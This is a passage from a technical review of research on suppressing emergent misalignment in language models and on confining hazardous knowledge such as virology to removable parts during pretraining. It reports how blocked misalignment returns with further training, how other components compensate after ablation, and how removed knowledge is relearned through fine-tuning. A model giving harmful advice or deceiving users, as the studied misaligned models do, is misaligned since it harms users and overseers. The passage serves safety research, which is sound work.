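|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 41% to 75% | 54% in some layers, 86% in all | 36% |
| Damage | Little found in a very small check | Coherence kept in some layers, reduced when removed from all | Not reported |
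| Unlabelled forms | Works on new prompts; other kinds of training data untested | A direction from insecure code fails | Partial; found without misaligned examples from the fine-tuned model |
| Persistence | Untested | Doubtful | Doubtful |

Removing the persona direction from every layer eliminated the most misalignment, about 86 per cent, but also made the answers less coherent. In the other cases, about a quarter or more of the misalignment remained. The evidence on whether these changes damage the models is incomplete. After Haseeb and Tahir restored the heads, their models became slightly more coherent, and the models' scores on 30 elementary mathematics questions changed by at most one. Such a short test would detect only a large loss, and Haseeb and Tahir say it doesn't show that the models keep their general ability.

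Unlabelled forms of misbehaviour are the most interesting test, because emergent misalignment is by definition broader than the examples that caused it. Haseeb and Tahir ranked heads with one set of prompts and reduced misalignment on another, so the heads affect more than the answers used to find them. Developers who did not know what had gone wrong in training would face a harder problem. They might estimate a direction from one kind of misbehaviour and remove it from a model that has a different kind. Li and colleagues found with Olmo that this can more than triple the rate of misaligned answers.

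The nearest evidence on persistence concerns the original model and training that starts from it. Nadaf deleted the persona subspace from six of the original model's weight matrices, then added the direction back in increasing amounts. The preference for misaligned text returned at the same amount as in the unedited model, as expected, since the later layers that respond to the direction were unchanged. But when Nadaf estimated the direction again from the edited model, about 97 per cent of it lay inside the deleted subspace, so the remaining matrices still supplied it.

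Two experiments that intervened during fine-tuning had opposite results. Nadaf removed the subspace from the model's activity at every step of training on bad advice, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing a random subspace left them at 27.5 per cent. The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the subspace may hold the capacity to play any bad character. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a fixed amount of the persona direction at each step while training a 7-billion-weight model on bad medical advice, and misaligned answers rose from about 24 to 50 per cent in three separate runs. They suggest that training compensated for the subtraction by relying more on the persona. Subtraction can push the activity along the direction below zero, which gives training something to correct, whereas Nadaf's method holds it at zero. Both experiments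 began with a model that was not yet misaligned, so they don't show whether existing misalignment would return after the part of the model responsible for it was disabled.

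## Behaviour that returns after its components are blocked

Blocking part of a model may suppress a behaviour only until further training restores it. The two experiments that intervened on a persona direction during fine-tuning had opposite results, and neither continued training to test whether an initial success would last. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) tested this by penalising a small set of internal features linked to emergent misalignment, which prevented most of it, and then training for longer.

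### Choosing what to block

Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model with 32 layers. They described the activity at layer 20 with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates this activity as a sum of a few directions from a fixed list of about 131,000. Each direction is called a feature, and a feature's activity is how much of it is in the sum.

To narrow these down, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on bad financial advice until it was misaligned. They ran the copy and the original on 44 prompts and kept the 250 features whose average activity had risen most in the copy and the 250 where it had fallen most.

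A feature can change during fine-tuning without affecting behaviour, so they tested each candidate by intervention. In the original model, they pushed the feature in the direction it had moved during fine-tuning and measured whether misalignment appeared. In the misaligned copy, they pushed it back and measured whether misalignment fell. For the most promising features, they repeated this at many strengths and compared each feature's effect at the strongest push that left no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent. They selected the 20 best features to block.

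### What the penalty prevented

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then returned to the original model and fine-tuned it again with an extra term in the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \cdot \text{mean over tokens of}\Big[\sum_{k \in K^+}\max(0,\, z_k - z_k^{0})^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-}\max(0,\, z_k^{0} - z_k)^2\Big].$$

Here $z_k$ is the activity of feature $k$ in the model being trained, and $z_k^0$ is its activity in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. $K^+$ contains the features that rose in the misaligned copy, and $K^-$ those that fell. If a feature in $K^+$ has an activity of 0.5 in the original, an activity of 0.8 in the model being trained adds 0.09 to the sum, and an activity of 0.3 adds nothing. The model is therefore penalized only for using the feature more than the original did.

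After one pass through the financial data without the penalty, 40 per cent of answers to a separate set of 29 prompts were misaligned. This fell to 21 per cent with $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and 2.8 per cent with $\lambda = 100{,}000$, but at the higher value 12 per cent of answers were incoherent. Ustaomeroglu and Qu avoided much of this incoherence by freezing layers 21 to 32 and training only the layers up to the blocked one. With this setup, misalignment fell from 38 to 3 per cent and incoherence stayed near its level without the penalty.

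In these experiments, the model is meant to learn to give bad advice on one subject without becoming harmful elsewhere, and it mostly did. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used the features from the financial data to constrain training in six areas, including health, law and code with security flaws. At $\lambda = 13{,}000$, misalignment fell by 93 per cent on average, while performance on the intended task fell by about 4 per cent in relative terms and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. Nadaf removed a persona subspace during training, but this also stopped the model from learning the bad advice.

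Blocking 20 random features did not reduce misalignment, and blocking the 20 that had changed most reduced it only partly, so it was worth testing features by intervention. The effect also depended on blocking many features together. Misalignment fell sharply when the set grew from 10 to 13 features, but blocking only the three added features had little effect.

### Training for longer

These results come from a single pass through 5,900 training examples. With longer training, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. The model that Ustaomeroglu and Qu examined most closely was trained for two passes with $\lambda = 3{,}000$, and about 32 per cent of its answers were misaligned. That is not far below the 40 per cent after one pass without any penalty, although the longer runs used a different schedule of step sizes.

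The penalty term stayed near zero throughout, so the blocked features had not returned. The behaviour may have come back because fine-tuning changed how the model represents information, so that the blocked features no longer meant the same thing. Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider this unlikely, partly because the autoencoder still reconstructed the activity at layer 20 well. This is weak evidence, since a good reconstruction doesn't show that each feature has kept its role.

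Misalignment also returned when layers 21 to 32 were frozen, so its return did not require those layers to learn to produce it from activity that looked harmless at layer 20, the blocked layer. Ustaomeroglu and Qu favour the remaining explanation, that the earlier layers had learned to send a similar signal through directions outside the blocked set.

### What patching showed

To locate the new route, they used patching, which replaces some of the model's activity with the original model's. Haseeb and Tahir did this with attention heads.

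In one experiment, each layer was patched, one layer at a time, while the model read the prompt. The model then wrote its answer without patching. Patching a layer before layer 20 reduced misalignment more than patching layer 20 or a later layer. None of the answers were incoherent or refusals, so the reduction wasn't due to general damage.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu call this "weak but consistent evidence" that the earlier layers set up the returning misalignment. The patch covers only the prompt, so later layers could still contribute while the model generates its response. The comparison between layers is also uneven, because the model attends to the prompt in every layer as it generates text. A patch at layer 5 can affect this attention in all later layers, whereas a patch at layer 25 affects it only in the last few. Earlier patches may therefore work better partly because they affect more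 of the network.

The other experiment patched layer 20 for every token as the model wrote its answer. Misalignment fell from about 32 per cent to zero. No answers were incoherent, and 2 per cent were refusals. The later layers kept their fine-tuned weights, so they could not produce the misalignment without something in the activity at layer 20. But the patch replaced all of that activity for each new token, not just a few directions. The experiment therefore shows that the signal passed through layer 20, but not that it was compact enough to remove separately.

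Ustaomeroglu and Qu also repeated the feature search on the model whose misalignment had returned. They found 20 features at layer 20 that could still induce and reduce misalignment, with about 0.6 times the average effect of the original set. Blocking 100 features drawn from both searches kept misalignment consistently lower during long training. This is consistent with alternative routes through the same layer, but the combined set was also five times as large. In their other comparisons, the number of blocked features mattered much more than which search they came from.

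### Compensation without training

A model can also make up for a missing part immediately, with no change to its weights. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in a language model with 7 billion weights in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a named player plays. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on an unrelated prompt and measured the change in the score of the model's preferred next token.

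When McGrath and colleagues disabled the attention heads in one layer, the score of the model's preferred token often fell by less than the layer had directly contributed to it. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where the effects were strongest, these two changes together made up for about 70 per cent of the lost contribution. They named this the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

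Some had suggested that dropout causes this recovery, because it trains a network to work with units missing. But McGrath and colleagues saw the recovery in a model trained without dropout. This puzzled them, because some of the model's weights seemed to compensate for damage that never occurs in normal use.

Later work suggests that much of the compensation comes from calculations that later layers perform whether or not anything is damaged. Suppose an early layer adds 10 points to a token's score and a later layer always subtracts 40 per cent of what the early layer adds, for a net contribution of 6. If we disable the early layer, the later layer has nothing to subtract, so the score falls by 6 instead of 10. The later layer's contribution has gone from −4 to 0, which looks like a repair even though the layer still follows the same rule.

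*Copy Suppression* (2023) found that two attention heads in GPT-2 Small, which normally work against the expected answer, accounted for 39 per cent of the compensation after ablation in one well-studied task. Other heads had no large negative effect beforehand and began to contribute only after the ablation, so they look more like backups.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that a single rule covers both cases. They asked four chat models whether statements were true and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. Instead of only switching these neurons off, they varied the neurons' signal in steps from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) to the value for the opposite answer ($\lambda = -1$). (This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the strength of a penalty.) A later component's contribution to the right answer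 roughly followed a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

If $\gamma$ is negative, the component's contribution rises as the signal weakens. With $\text{own} = 1$ and $\gamma = -1$, it contributes 0 normally and 1 when the signal is gone. Such a component would look like an idle backup, even though its contribution changes linearly with the signal and no switch turns it on.

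Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the rule, so the rule may not cover every case. The evidence from the chat models comes from one true-or-false task and components selected because their weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity.

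Components also often oppose each other when none has been disabled. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's output in five of seven families of language models. The pattern develops during pretraining, and a layer cancels more when the layer before it contributes more. This pattern can't fully explain compensation, because GPT-2 compensates for missing heads but doesn't show it.

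*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports similar compensation in an image model. The compensation depended on what the disabled block had computed as well as on the size of the disturbance. But *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports that a model that makes predictions from tables of data typically did not recover from changes to its early layers.

When other components compensate for a disabled part in this way, some of the misbehaviour remains, and developers can measure it as soon as they disable the part. Such compensation may account for some of the misbehaviour left after Haseeb and Tahir restored five attention heads, although they didn't test this. It is a poor explanation for the return of misalignment in *BLOCK-EM*, because the misalignment came back only after further training. The penalty also held features near their original activity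 instead of removing them, so other components had no missing signal to replace.

### Relearning in other neurons

Relearning requires changes to the weights, so a test immediately after an ablation can't detect it. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, demonstrated relearning in three small language models trained to label names of people, places and organisations. They ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the models on the labelling task.

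The table gives results for DistilBERT, a model with 66 million weights. The F1 score combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its labels that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

| Stage | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 |
| After pruning | 0.034 |
| After two passes of retraining | 0.915 |
| After eight passes of retraining | 0.928 |

The neurons most responsive to place names were originally concentrated in the last layer. After retraining, the most responsive neurons were most common two layers earlier, and they tended to be ones that had already responded to related words. One had responded to words including "Egyptian" and "Bronze", and after retraining it also responded to "Maltese" and "Damascus". Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were primed to take over, but caution that the link between a neuron's old and new roles is not clear.

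The experiment shows that the pruned neurons were replaceable, but the retraining data contained labelled place names, which made it easy for the models to regain the ability. There was also no comparison with a model that had never learned the task. Removing half of the neurons also causes general damage. In DistilGPT2, another of the three models, pruning the place-name neurons lowered the F1 score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while pruning the same number at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The ranking evidently did not identify the neurons that this model needed most.

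More recent studies of unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose particular content, allow a harder test because the later training need not include that content. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on separate, harmless data can bring back what a model had unlearned. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) attributes such failures to neurons that learn to suppress the knowledge without removing it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers two other explanations. The unlearning may have changed the weights so little that almost any further change can undo it, or the lost content may share features with other content that the new training strengthens.

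### Necessary now, replaceable later

A behaviour can depend on one part of a trained network even though training could also put it elsewhere. Suppose a behaviour has strength $m = f_1 + 0.2f_2$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are two features that start at zero, and training rewards the model for bringing $m$ to 1. The gradient for $f_2$ is a fifth as large as the gradient for $f_1$, so $f_2$ grows a fifth as fast, and each unit of it also has a fifth of the effect. By the end of training, $f_1$ supplies 96 per cent of the behaviour. Ablating $f_1$ would remove nearly all of the behaviour, which would suggest that the behaviour is located there.

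If a penalty holds $f_1$ at zero from the start, the behaviour can grow only through $f_2$. It then takes about 26 times as many steps to develop but reaches the same strength, so after a short run the penalty would appear to have worked.

In the example, the behaviour would not return after $f_1$ was blocked if $f_2$ had no effect on $m$. One layer has 131,000 features and many more directions than that, so most behaviours are likely to have some alternative route, but blocking more of these routes should make the remaining ones slower. The behaviour also returns only if something in training favours it. In *BLOCK-EM*, every pass through the data rewarded bad advice, which is a much stronger push towards misalignment than fine-tuning on harmless text. The paper's results therefore don't show how long the suppression would last if developers blocked the features and then trained the model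 on something else.

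## Knowledge confined to removable parts during pretraining

Ordinary training can put a behaviour almost anywhere in a network, which makes it hard to find and remove afterwards. Developers could instead choose a part of the network before training and steer the unwanted material into it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes labelling some of the training data, restricting which weights the labelled examples can change, and deleting those weights after training. Its language-model experiments, and later work that builds on them, aim to remove knowledge of a subject, such as virology, rather than a tendency to misbehave.

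### Restricting what each example can change

In ordinary training, an example can change every weight that contributed to the prediction. In its simplest form, gradient routing adds a mask $m$ to the usual rule:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, m_w(\text{label})\,\frac{\partial \text{loss}}{\partial w}$$

Training on an example changes a weight as usual if the mask is 1 and keeps it the same if the mask is 0, although the weight is still used in the prediction. To confine knowledge of virology, developers would reserve some units and set the mask to 0 for all weights outside them whenever the text is about virology. After training, they would delete the reserved units.

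The mask controls which data shape a part of the network, but it doesn't control everything that part can represent. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, 32 in this case, and then reconstructs the image from them. They routed the handwritten digits 0 to 4 to the first half of the list and 5 to 9 to the second half. To check the split, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct all ten digits from the second half alone. Its average error was 0.08 on 5 to 9 and 0.32 on 0 to 4, so the second half held little information about 0 to 4.

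This split depended on an L1 penalty on the 32 numbers. Without the penalty, an autoencoder trained only on the digits 5 to 9 encoded the digits 0 to 4 just as well, with an error of 0.08 on both. Presumably the strokes in one set of digits are enough to describe the other. A language model could similarly learn some of what it needs for virology from general biology, however carefully developers route the virology texts.

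Cloud and colleagues use a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate for language models. They tested it on a 28-million-weight model trained on simple children's stories. They wanted the model to be bad at stories mentioning forests or trees, which made up a fifth of the data, and good at the rest. They first added new units to some layers. During training, they lowered the learning rate of the original units in those layers on selected tokens of the forest stories, so that mainly the new units learned from those tokens. They then deleted the new units and trained the model briefly on the other stories to repair the damage. Deleting the extra units from a model trained without this routing had almost no effect, so the loss of knowledge came from the routing.

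### Absorption when labels are missing

If developers can label the virology texts, they could leave them out of the training data, which is called data filtering. Researchers treat filtering as the standard to beat because the resulting model has never seen the material. But filtering depends on good labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98 per cent of the hazardous documents. Only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are hazardous, and using it would remove over 8 per cent of the training data. A less sensitive classifier would remove less harmless text but miss more hazardous text, and the model would learn from the text it missed.

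Gradient routing can work with incomplete labels because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In their proposed explanation, labelled examples first create useful features in the reserved part. These features also help to predict similar unlabelled examples, because the reserved part is active for those too. This reduces the error on the unlabelled examples, which weakens the pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same features.

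A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose that predicting a subject well takes a total strength of 1, made up of $a$ in the reserved part and $b$ in the rest of the network. Both start at zero, and each example increases the strengths it can change in proportion to the remaining error, $1 - a - b$. Labelled examples can change only $a$, while unlabelled ones change both. If half of the examples are labelled, $a$ increases with every example and $b$ with only half of them. Training therefore ends with $a = 2/3$ and $b = 1/3$, and deleting the reserved part leaves a third of the original strength. If the labelled examples were filtered out instead, the unlabelled half would eventually bring the whole network's strength to 1, and there would be no part to delete.

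If a share $u$ of the examples is unlabelled, the strength left after deletion is $u/(1+u)$, or a sixth when $u$ is 20 per cent. Less could be left in a real network, because units with strong outgoing connections get larger gradients on their incoming ones. A part that already handles a subject may therefore learn more from each new example. More could be left if the unlabelled examples require something the labelled ones never taught.

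In the story experiment, routing removed more knowledge of forest stories than filtering whenever some of these stories were unlabelled, even after Cloud and colleagues retrained the models on 64 forest stories. With complete labels, filtering was the most robust to retraining. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of routed data. In a forum discussion of the paper, *Gradient Routing*, a question about this damage drew the concession that the method as applied there "hurts performance a lot".

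The same experiment included DEMix, an earlier design in which one expert processes only labelled forest stories and another processes everything else. When some forest stories were unlabelled, removing the forest expert did not remove the knowledge, because the other expert had to predict the unlabelled ones alone and so learned about forests too. This fits the proposed mechanism, since absorption requires the reserved part to be active on unlabelled text.

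Absorption also seems to extend to related words. In a model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. After training, the output tokens most aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed.

They then tried to remove virology from a model with 700 million weights by routing 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 MLP units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by even more, 1.94, on general web text. After 32 steps of training on general text and 20 steps on two of the hazardous texts, the increases were 0.18 on the biology texts and 0.03 on general text. The biology increase was still 0.17 when they left the 20 routed tokens out of the measurement, so the model had lost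 more than the ability to predict those words. However, retraining on two hazardous texts is a very weak test of whether someone could restore the knowledge.

### Selective Gradient Masking

Cloud and colleagues apply their masks to the activations of units. When a mask blocks a unit, no gradient passes back through it. This changes the gradients of earlier layers, including any reserved units there, and disrupts what they learn. The weights leading out of the blocked unit can still change, so some of the unwanted knowledge gets into the rest of the network. Shilov and colleagues avoid both problems with Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which computes all the gradients normally and then sets some of them to zero just before the weights change.

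They reserve one of the 32 attention heads and a small share of the MLP units in every layer. To remove biology, they then apply three rules:

| Training text | Parts active in the prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Whole network | Reserved part only |
| Labelled as another subject | Everything except the reserved part | Everything except the reserved part |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | Whole network |

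The second rule trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved part, so deleting that part should do less damage. The third rule makes absorption possible.

In the main experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Using labels from Wikipedia's own classifier, they put all biology articles into the first group and a random 10 per cent of the others into the second. They treated the rest as unlabelled, although the classifier had assigned those articles to other subjects too. Articles classified under other subjects can still contain some biology, so the labels are realistically imperfect.

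They compared this model with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss, so 95 per cent means it needs only 5 per cent of its full training.

| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
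|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The general-knowledge figures for filtering are negative because the compute it saved was used to train the filtered models on more general text. SGTM slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5 or 6 per cent (the paper gives both figures).

SGTM removed the most knowledge of biology and preserved more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. Its advantage over the weak filter is less clear, because the weak filter already removed most biology and lost far less medicine and chemistry than SGTM did. Shilov and colleagues concede that these figures might make filtering look practical, but argue that the largest models learn so efficiently that they could pick up a dangerous subject from a few documents the filter missed. They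 also tried removing military topics instead of biology, with similar results.

### How long relearning takes

Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on data that was half biology and counted how many biology tokens it needed to match an ordinary model.

| Method of removal | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
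| SGTM | 92 million |

RMU is a standard unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representations of the unwanted text. Its effect was quickly reversed, which suggests that most of the biology knowledge was still in the weights. The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, and the SGTM model needed further training on about two thirds of that amount to catch up.

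This is close to the persistence test, which compares the ablated model with one that never had the knowledge. The comparison isn't perfect, because the SGTM model was also slightly worse at general knowledge, and a weaker model may relearn anything more slowly. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at about the SGTM model's level of general knowledge. The SGTM model then needed about as many steps to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one, and was ahead of the strictly filtered one only for roughly the first 100 steps. Its loss on biology also fell faster at first than the weakly filtered model's. The researchers take this as a sign that SGTM had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

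### How much leaks into the rest

To measure absorption more precisely, Shilov and colleagues trained models with up to 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They hid the labels of some Spanish stories and measured each model's loss on Spanish after the ablation. They then worked out how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to train on to reach the same loss. The leakage is this number divided by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens.

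With a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, the largest model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000, a leakage of about 0.7 per cent. Leakage stayed below 2 per cent when 40 per cent of the Spanish was unlabelled, whereas filtering has a leakage of 100 per cent by definition. Larger models leaked less than smaller ones, though all were tiny by current standards.

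These figures may understate how much knowledge of Spanish remained. An ablated model can give Spanish words unreasonably low probabilities, which raises the loss even if the model retains some of that knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other experiments by fitting one adjustment per token to the model's output scores, but not when they measured leakage.

The unlabelled stories were also a random sample of the Spanish ones. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual documents, such as a hazardous protocol in the middle of a harmless article. Absorption depends on unlabelled text resembling labelled text, so it may work less well for the documents a classifier misses. The Wikipedia experiment is better evidence on this point because its labelling errors were natural.

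Shilov and colleagues also looked for evidence of absorption in the gradients. They took a model trained with complete labels and computed the gradients for new stories without masking. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish stories produced much larger gradients in the reserved part than in the rest of the network, as expected if absorption occurs. But the rest of the network received only slightly smaller gradients from Spanish than from English. If the size of a gradient measures how much a part learns, this is hard to reconcile with the low leakage. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients matters too.

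### One core and several modules

Some developers may want to keep the dangerous knowledge for certain users. A vaccine laboratory might need a model that knows virology, while the public gets one that doesn't. SGTM in its main form is poorly suited to this, because even with the reserved part still active, the Wikipedia model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15 per cent of the compute. Letting biology text change more of the shared weights, and enlarging the reserved part, raised that figure to 70 per cent but made removal somewhat less complete. The ablated model then matched an ordinary model trained with 12 per cent of the compute, instead of 1 per cent.

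Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a method for this purpose, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). Each transformer layer has a large core MLP that is always active and one small module for each restricted subject. The output of these MLPs is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

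where $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. GRAM has no learned router. The label of the text determines which modules are on during training, and the developer decides afterwards.

When a batch of text is about virology, the core and the virology module are both active. The batch always updates the module, but it updates the core and the other shared weights only with a set probability. General text always updates the core, and occasionally a random module is switched on and updated too. This trains the core to work both with and without modules.

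In a test on children's stories, the model was trained with different probabilities that its shared core would learn from restricted text. Raising this probability from 0 to 1 made the model better at restricted topics with the right module on, but also with the module off, when it should lack that knowledge. Modules also need to be on for some of the general text during training. When they never were, the core performed worse whenever a module was on. When a module was always on, the core came to depend on it and performed much worse alone.

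### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues convert losses into a compute ratio:

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{\text{ordinary training steps needed to reach the model's loss}}{\text{steps in the full ordinary run}}$$

In the story experiment, a GRAM model without the module for stories about deadlines had a compute ratio of 0.61 on those stories, meaning it predicted them as well as the ordinary model did 61% of the way through training. With the module for stories about alien encounters on, the ratio on those stories was 0.99.

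A ratio of 0.61 is informative mainly in comparison with the 0.65 scored by a filtered model, which had never trained on the deadline stories. It doesn't mean that 61 per cent of the knowledge about deadlines remained, because much of the early fall in loss comes from learning grammar and common words, which every story teaches.

The table gives averages over five versions of each model, one for general use and four that each keep a single restricted topic. The last column shows the ratio for the removed topics after fine-tuning on 128 examples from each.

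| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Low-rank adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering in every column. The adapter models scored lower on removed topics, but they were also worse at general stories, so the lower scores are hard to attribute to better removal. Fine-tuning almost completely reversed the unlearning.

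Sample outputs illustrate what the model loses when the alien module is off. One prompt describes a boy who wakes to a strange whirring sound outside his home. With the module on, the story continues with a small, glowing alien. With it off, the story is still fluent, but the boy finds tiny robots working in the fields instead.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The more realistic experiments used models with 800 million weights. The general data were 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, with about 40 million tokens each. Lisp stood in for a specialised or private body of code. Roland and colleagues included papers on other subjects in the general data so that a module couldn't score well just by learning what scientific papers look like.

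On general text, GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering, both on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. The main difference was that filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model, while GRAM needed only one, with the same compute budget as an ordinary model.

Roland and colleagues then trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, using proportionally more data for the larger ones. The compute ratio on removed subjects fell as models grew, for both filtering and GRAM. The researchers suggest that small models spend most of their training on general language, while larger ones gain more from subject-specific facts, which a model trained without that subject can't pick up elsewhere.

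They trained with each method only once at each of the two largest sizes, 2 and 5 billion weights. At 5 billion, GRAM also did better than expected on virology with its module on. They attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients from different batches, which they had not offset by lowering the share of virology text. The trend on removed subjects is encouraging, but the largest leading models have far more than 5 billion weights.

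### What routing adds to adapters

With complete labels, low-rank adapters did about as well as GRAM in the realistic experiments. To build the adapters, Roland and colleagues trained a base model on general text only, froze it, and trained a separate adapter on each restricted subject, mixed with general text. This also takes a single training budget, and it is easier to set up because pretraining the base model needs no special rules.

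The type of module made little difference in models with 100 million weights. Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules as low-rank adapters and, conversely, trained small MLPs on top of a frozen base model, and the results depended on the training procedure instead. Any advantage of GRAM must therefore come from training the core and the modules together.

One advantage appears when labels are missing. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data and retrained models with 400 million weights. With filtering and adapters, the unlabelled text counted as general, so the base model learned virology from the unlabelled virology papers. In GRAM, the core and all the modules were active on unlabelled text, and all of them learned from it. With every module or adapter off, the models had these compute ratios:

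| Method | Restricted subjects | General text |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Filtering | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Low-rank adapters | 0.85 | 0.99 |

GRAM removed far more of the restricted subjects but did slightly worse on general text. Roland and colleagues attribute the removal to absorption but did not test the mechanism directly. They also had to shrink the modules to about an eighth of their usual size for the method to work well in this setting. The test was also a hard one for filtering, because half of the labels were lost at random. Shilov and colleagues varied the accuracy of the labels in their bilingual experiment and found that SGTM's advantage disappeared when the classifier caught every Spanish story.

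GRAM's other advantage is that its modules work together. Four modules allow 16 combinations, so one user could have virology and Lisp while another has only cybersecurity. GRAM did as well on virology with all four modules on as with the virology module alone, whereas turning on all four adapters made performance worse on every subject. Roland and colleagues can't yet explain why GRAM combines better, since it never trained with all the modules on in this experiment. Each adapter, however, trained without the others, so nothing in its training discouraged interference between them.

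### Limits on what removal achieves

Cloud and colleagues point out that much of what someone needs to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology. Removing all of it would make the model useless to biologists, and leaving it in may let the model infer the rest. They hope routing gives a better trade-off than filtering, but don't claim it removes the problem. The losses in medicine and chemistry in the Wikipedia experiment show how much useful knowledge can be lost, even when the subject being removed has an obvious boundary.

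Roland and colleagues' relearning tests on the four subjects also assume an attacker with few resources. They fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens per subject, with many passes through the text allowed. That is about 1.3 per cent of what the 800-million-weight model had seen on each subject, and about 0.2 per cent for the largest model. Larger models resisted fine-tuning better, but the fixed amount of text was also a smaller share of their training data on each subject. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with much more data to recover some of the knowledge, as happens with filtered models. Shilov and colleagues used a far larger fine-tuning budget, but only on a model with 254 million weights.

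None of these language models went through the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. That training changes weights throughout the network, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether it would strengthen or weaken the separation. If developers did this training with all the modules on, for instance, the core might learn from answers that the virology module had made possible.

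The main measure is loss, which is an average over many tokens. Shilov and colleagues checked that the higher loss on biology came from many tokens rather than a few extreme ones. But loss doesn't measure whether a model can help someone carry out a dangerous procedure. Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small for tests of dangerous abilities to give meaningful results. They also expect that an attacker could supply the missing information in the prompt, as with a model trained on filtered data.

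The evidence comes from closely connected groups, since Cloud is an author on all three papers. Roland and colleagues describe concurrent work by Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan that has a similar aim but isolates many individual facts instead of a few broad subjects.

### Knowledge of a subject and a disposition to misbehave

These results are better on the four tests of containment than those for emergent misalignment, but virology is also an easier target. It has its own vocabulary and a large body of facts, and a model that hasn't seen those facts can't easily recover them from unrelated text. A disposition to deceive users could appear on any subject, and may need no knowledge beyond what the model uses to answer honestly.

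Training data is also harder to label for a disposition than for a topic. A classifier can usually recognise a virology paper from its words, but the same sentence may be honest in one conversation and deceptive in another. The abilities used in misbehaviour also have harmless uses, such as writing a villain's lines, and Nadaf could not remove the tendency to misbehave while preserving the ability to write such lines.

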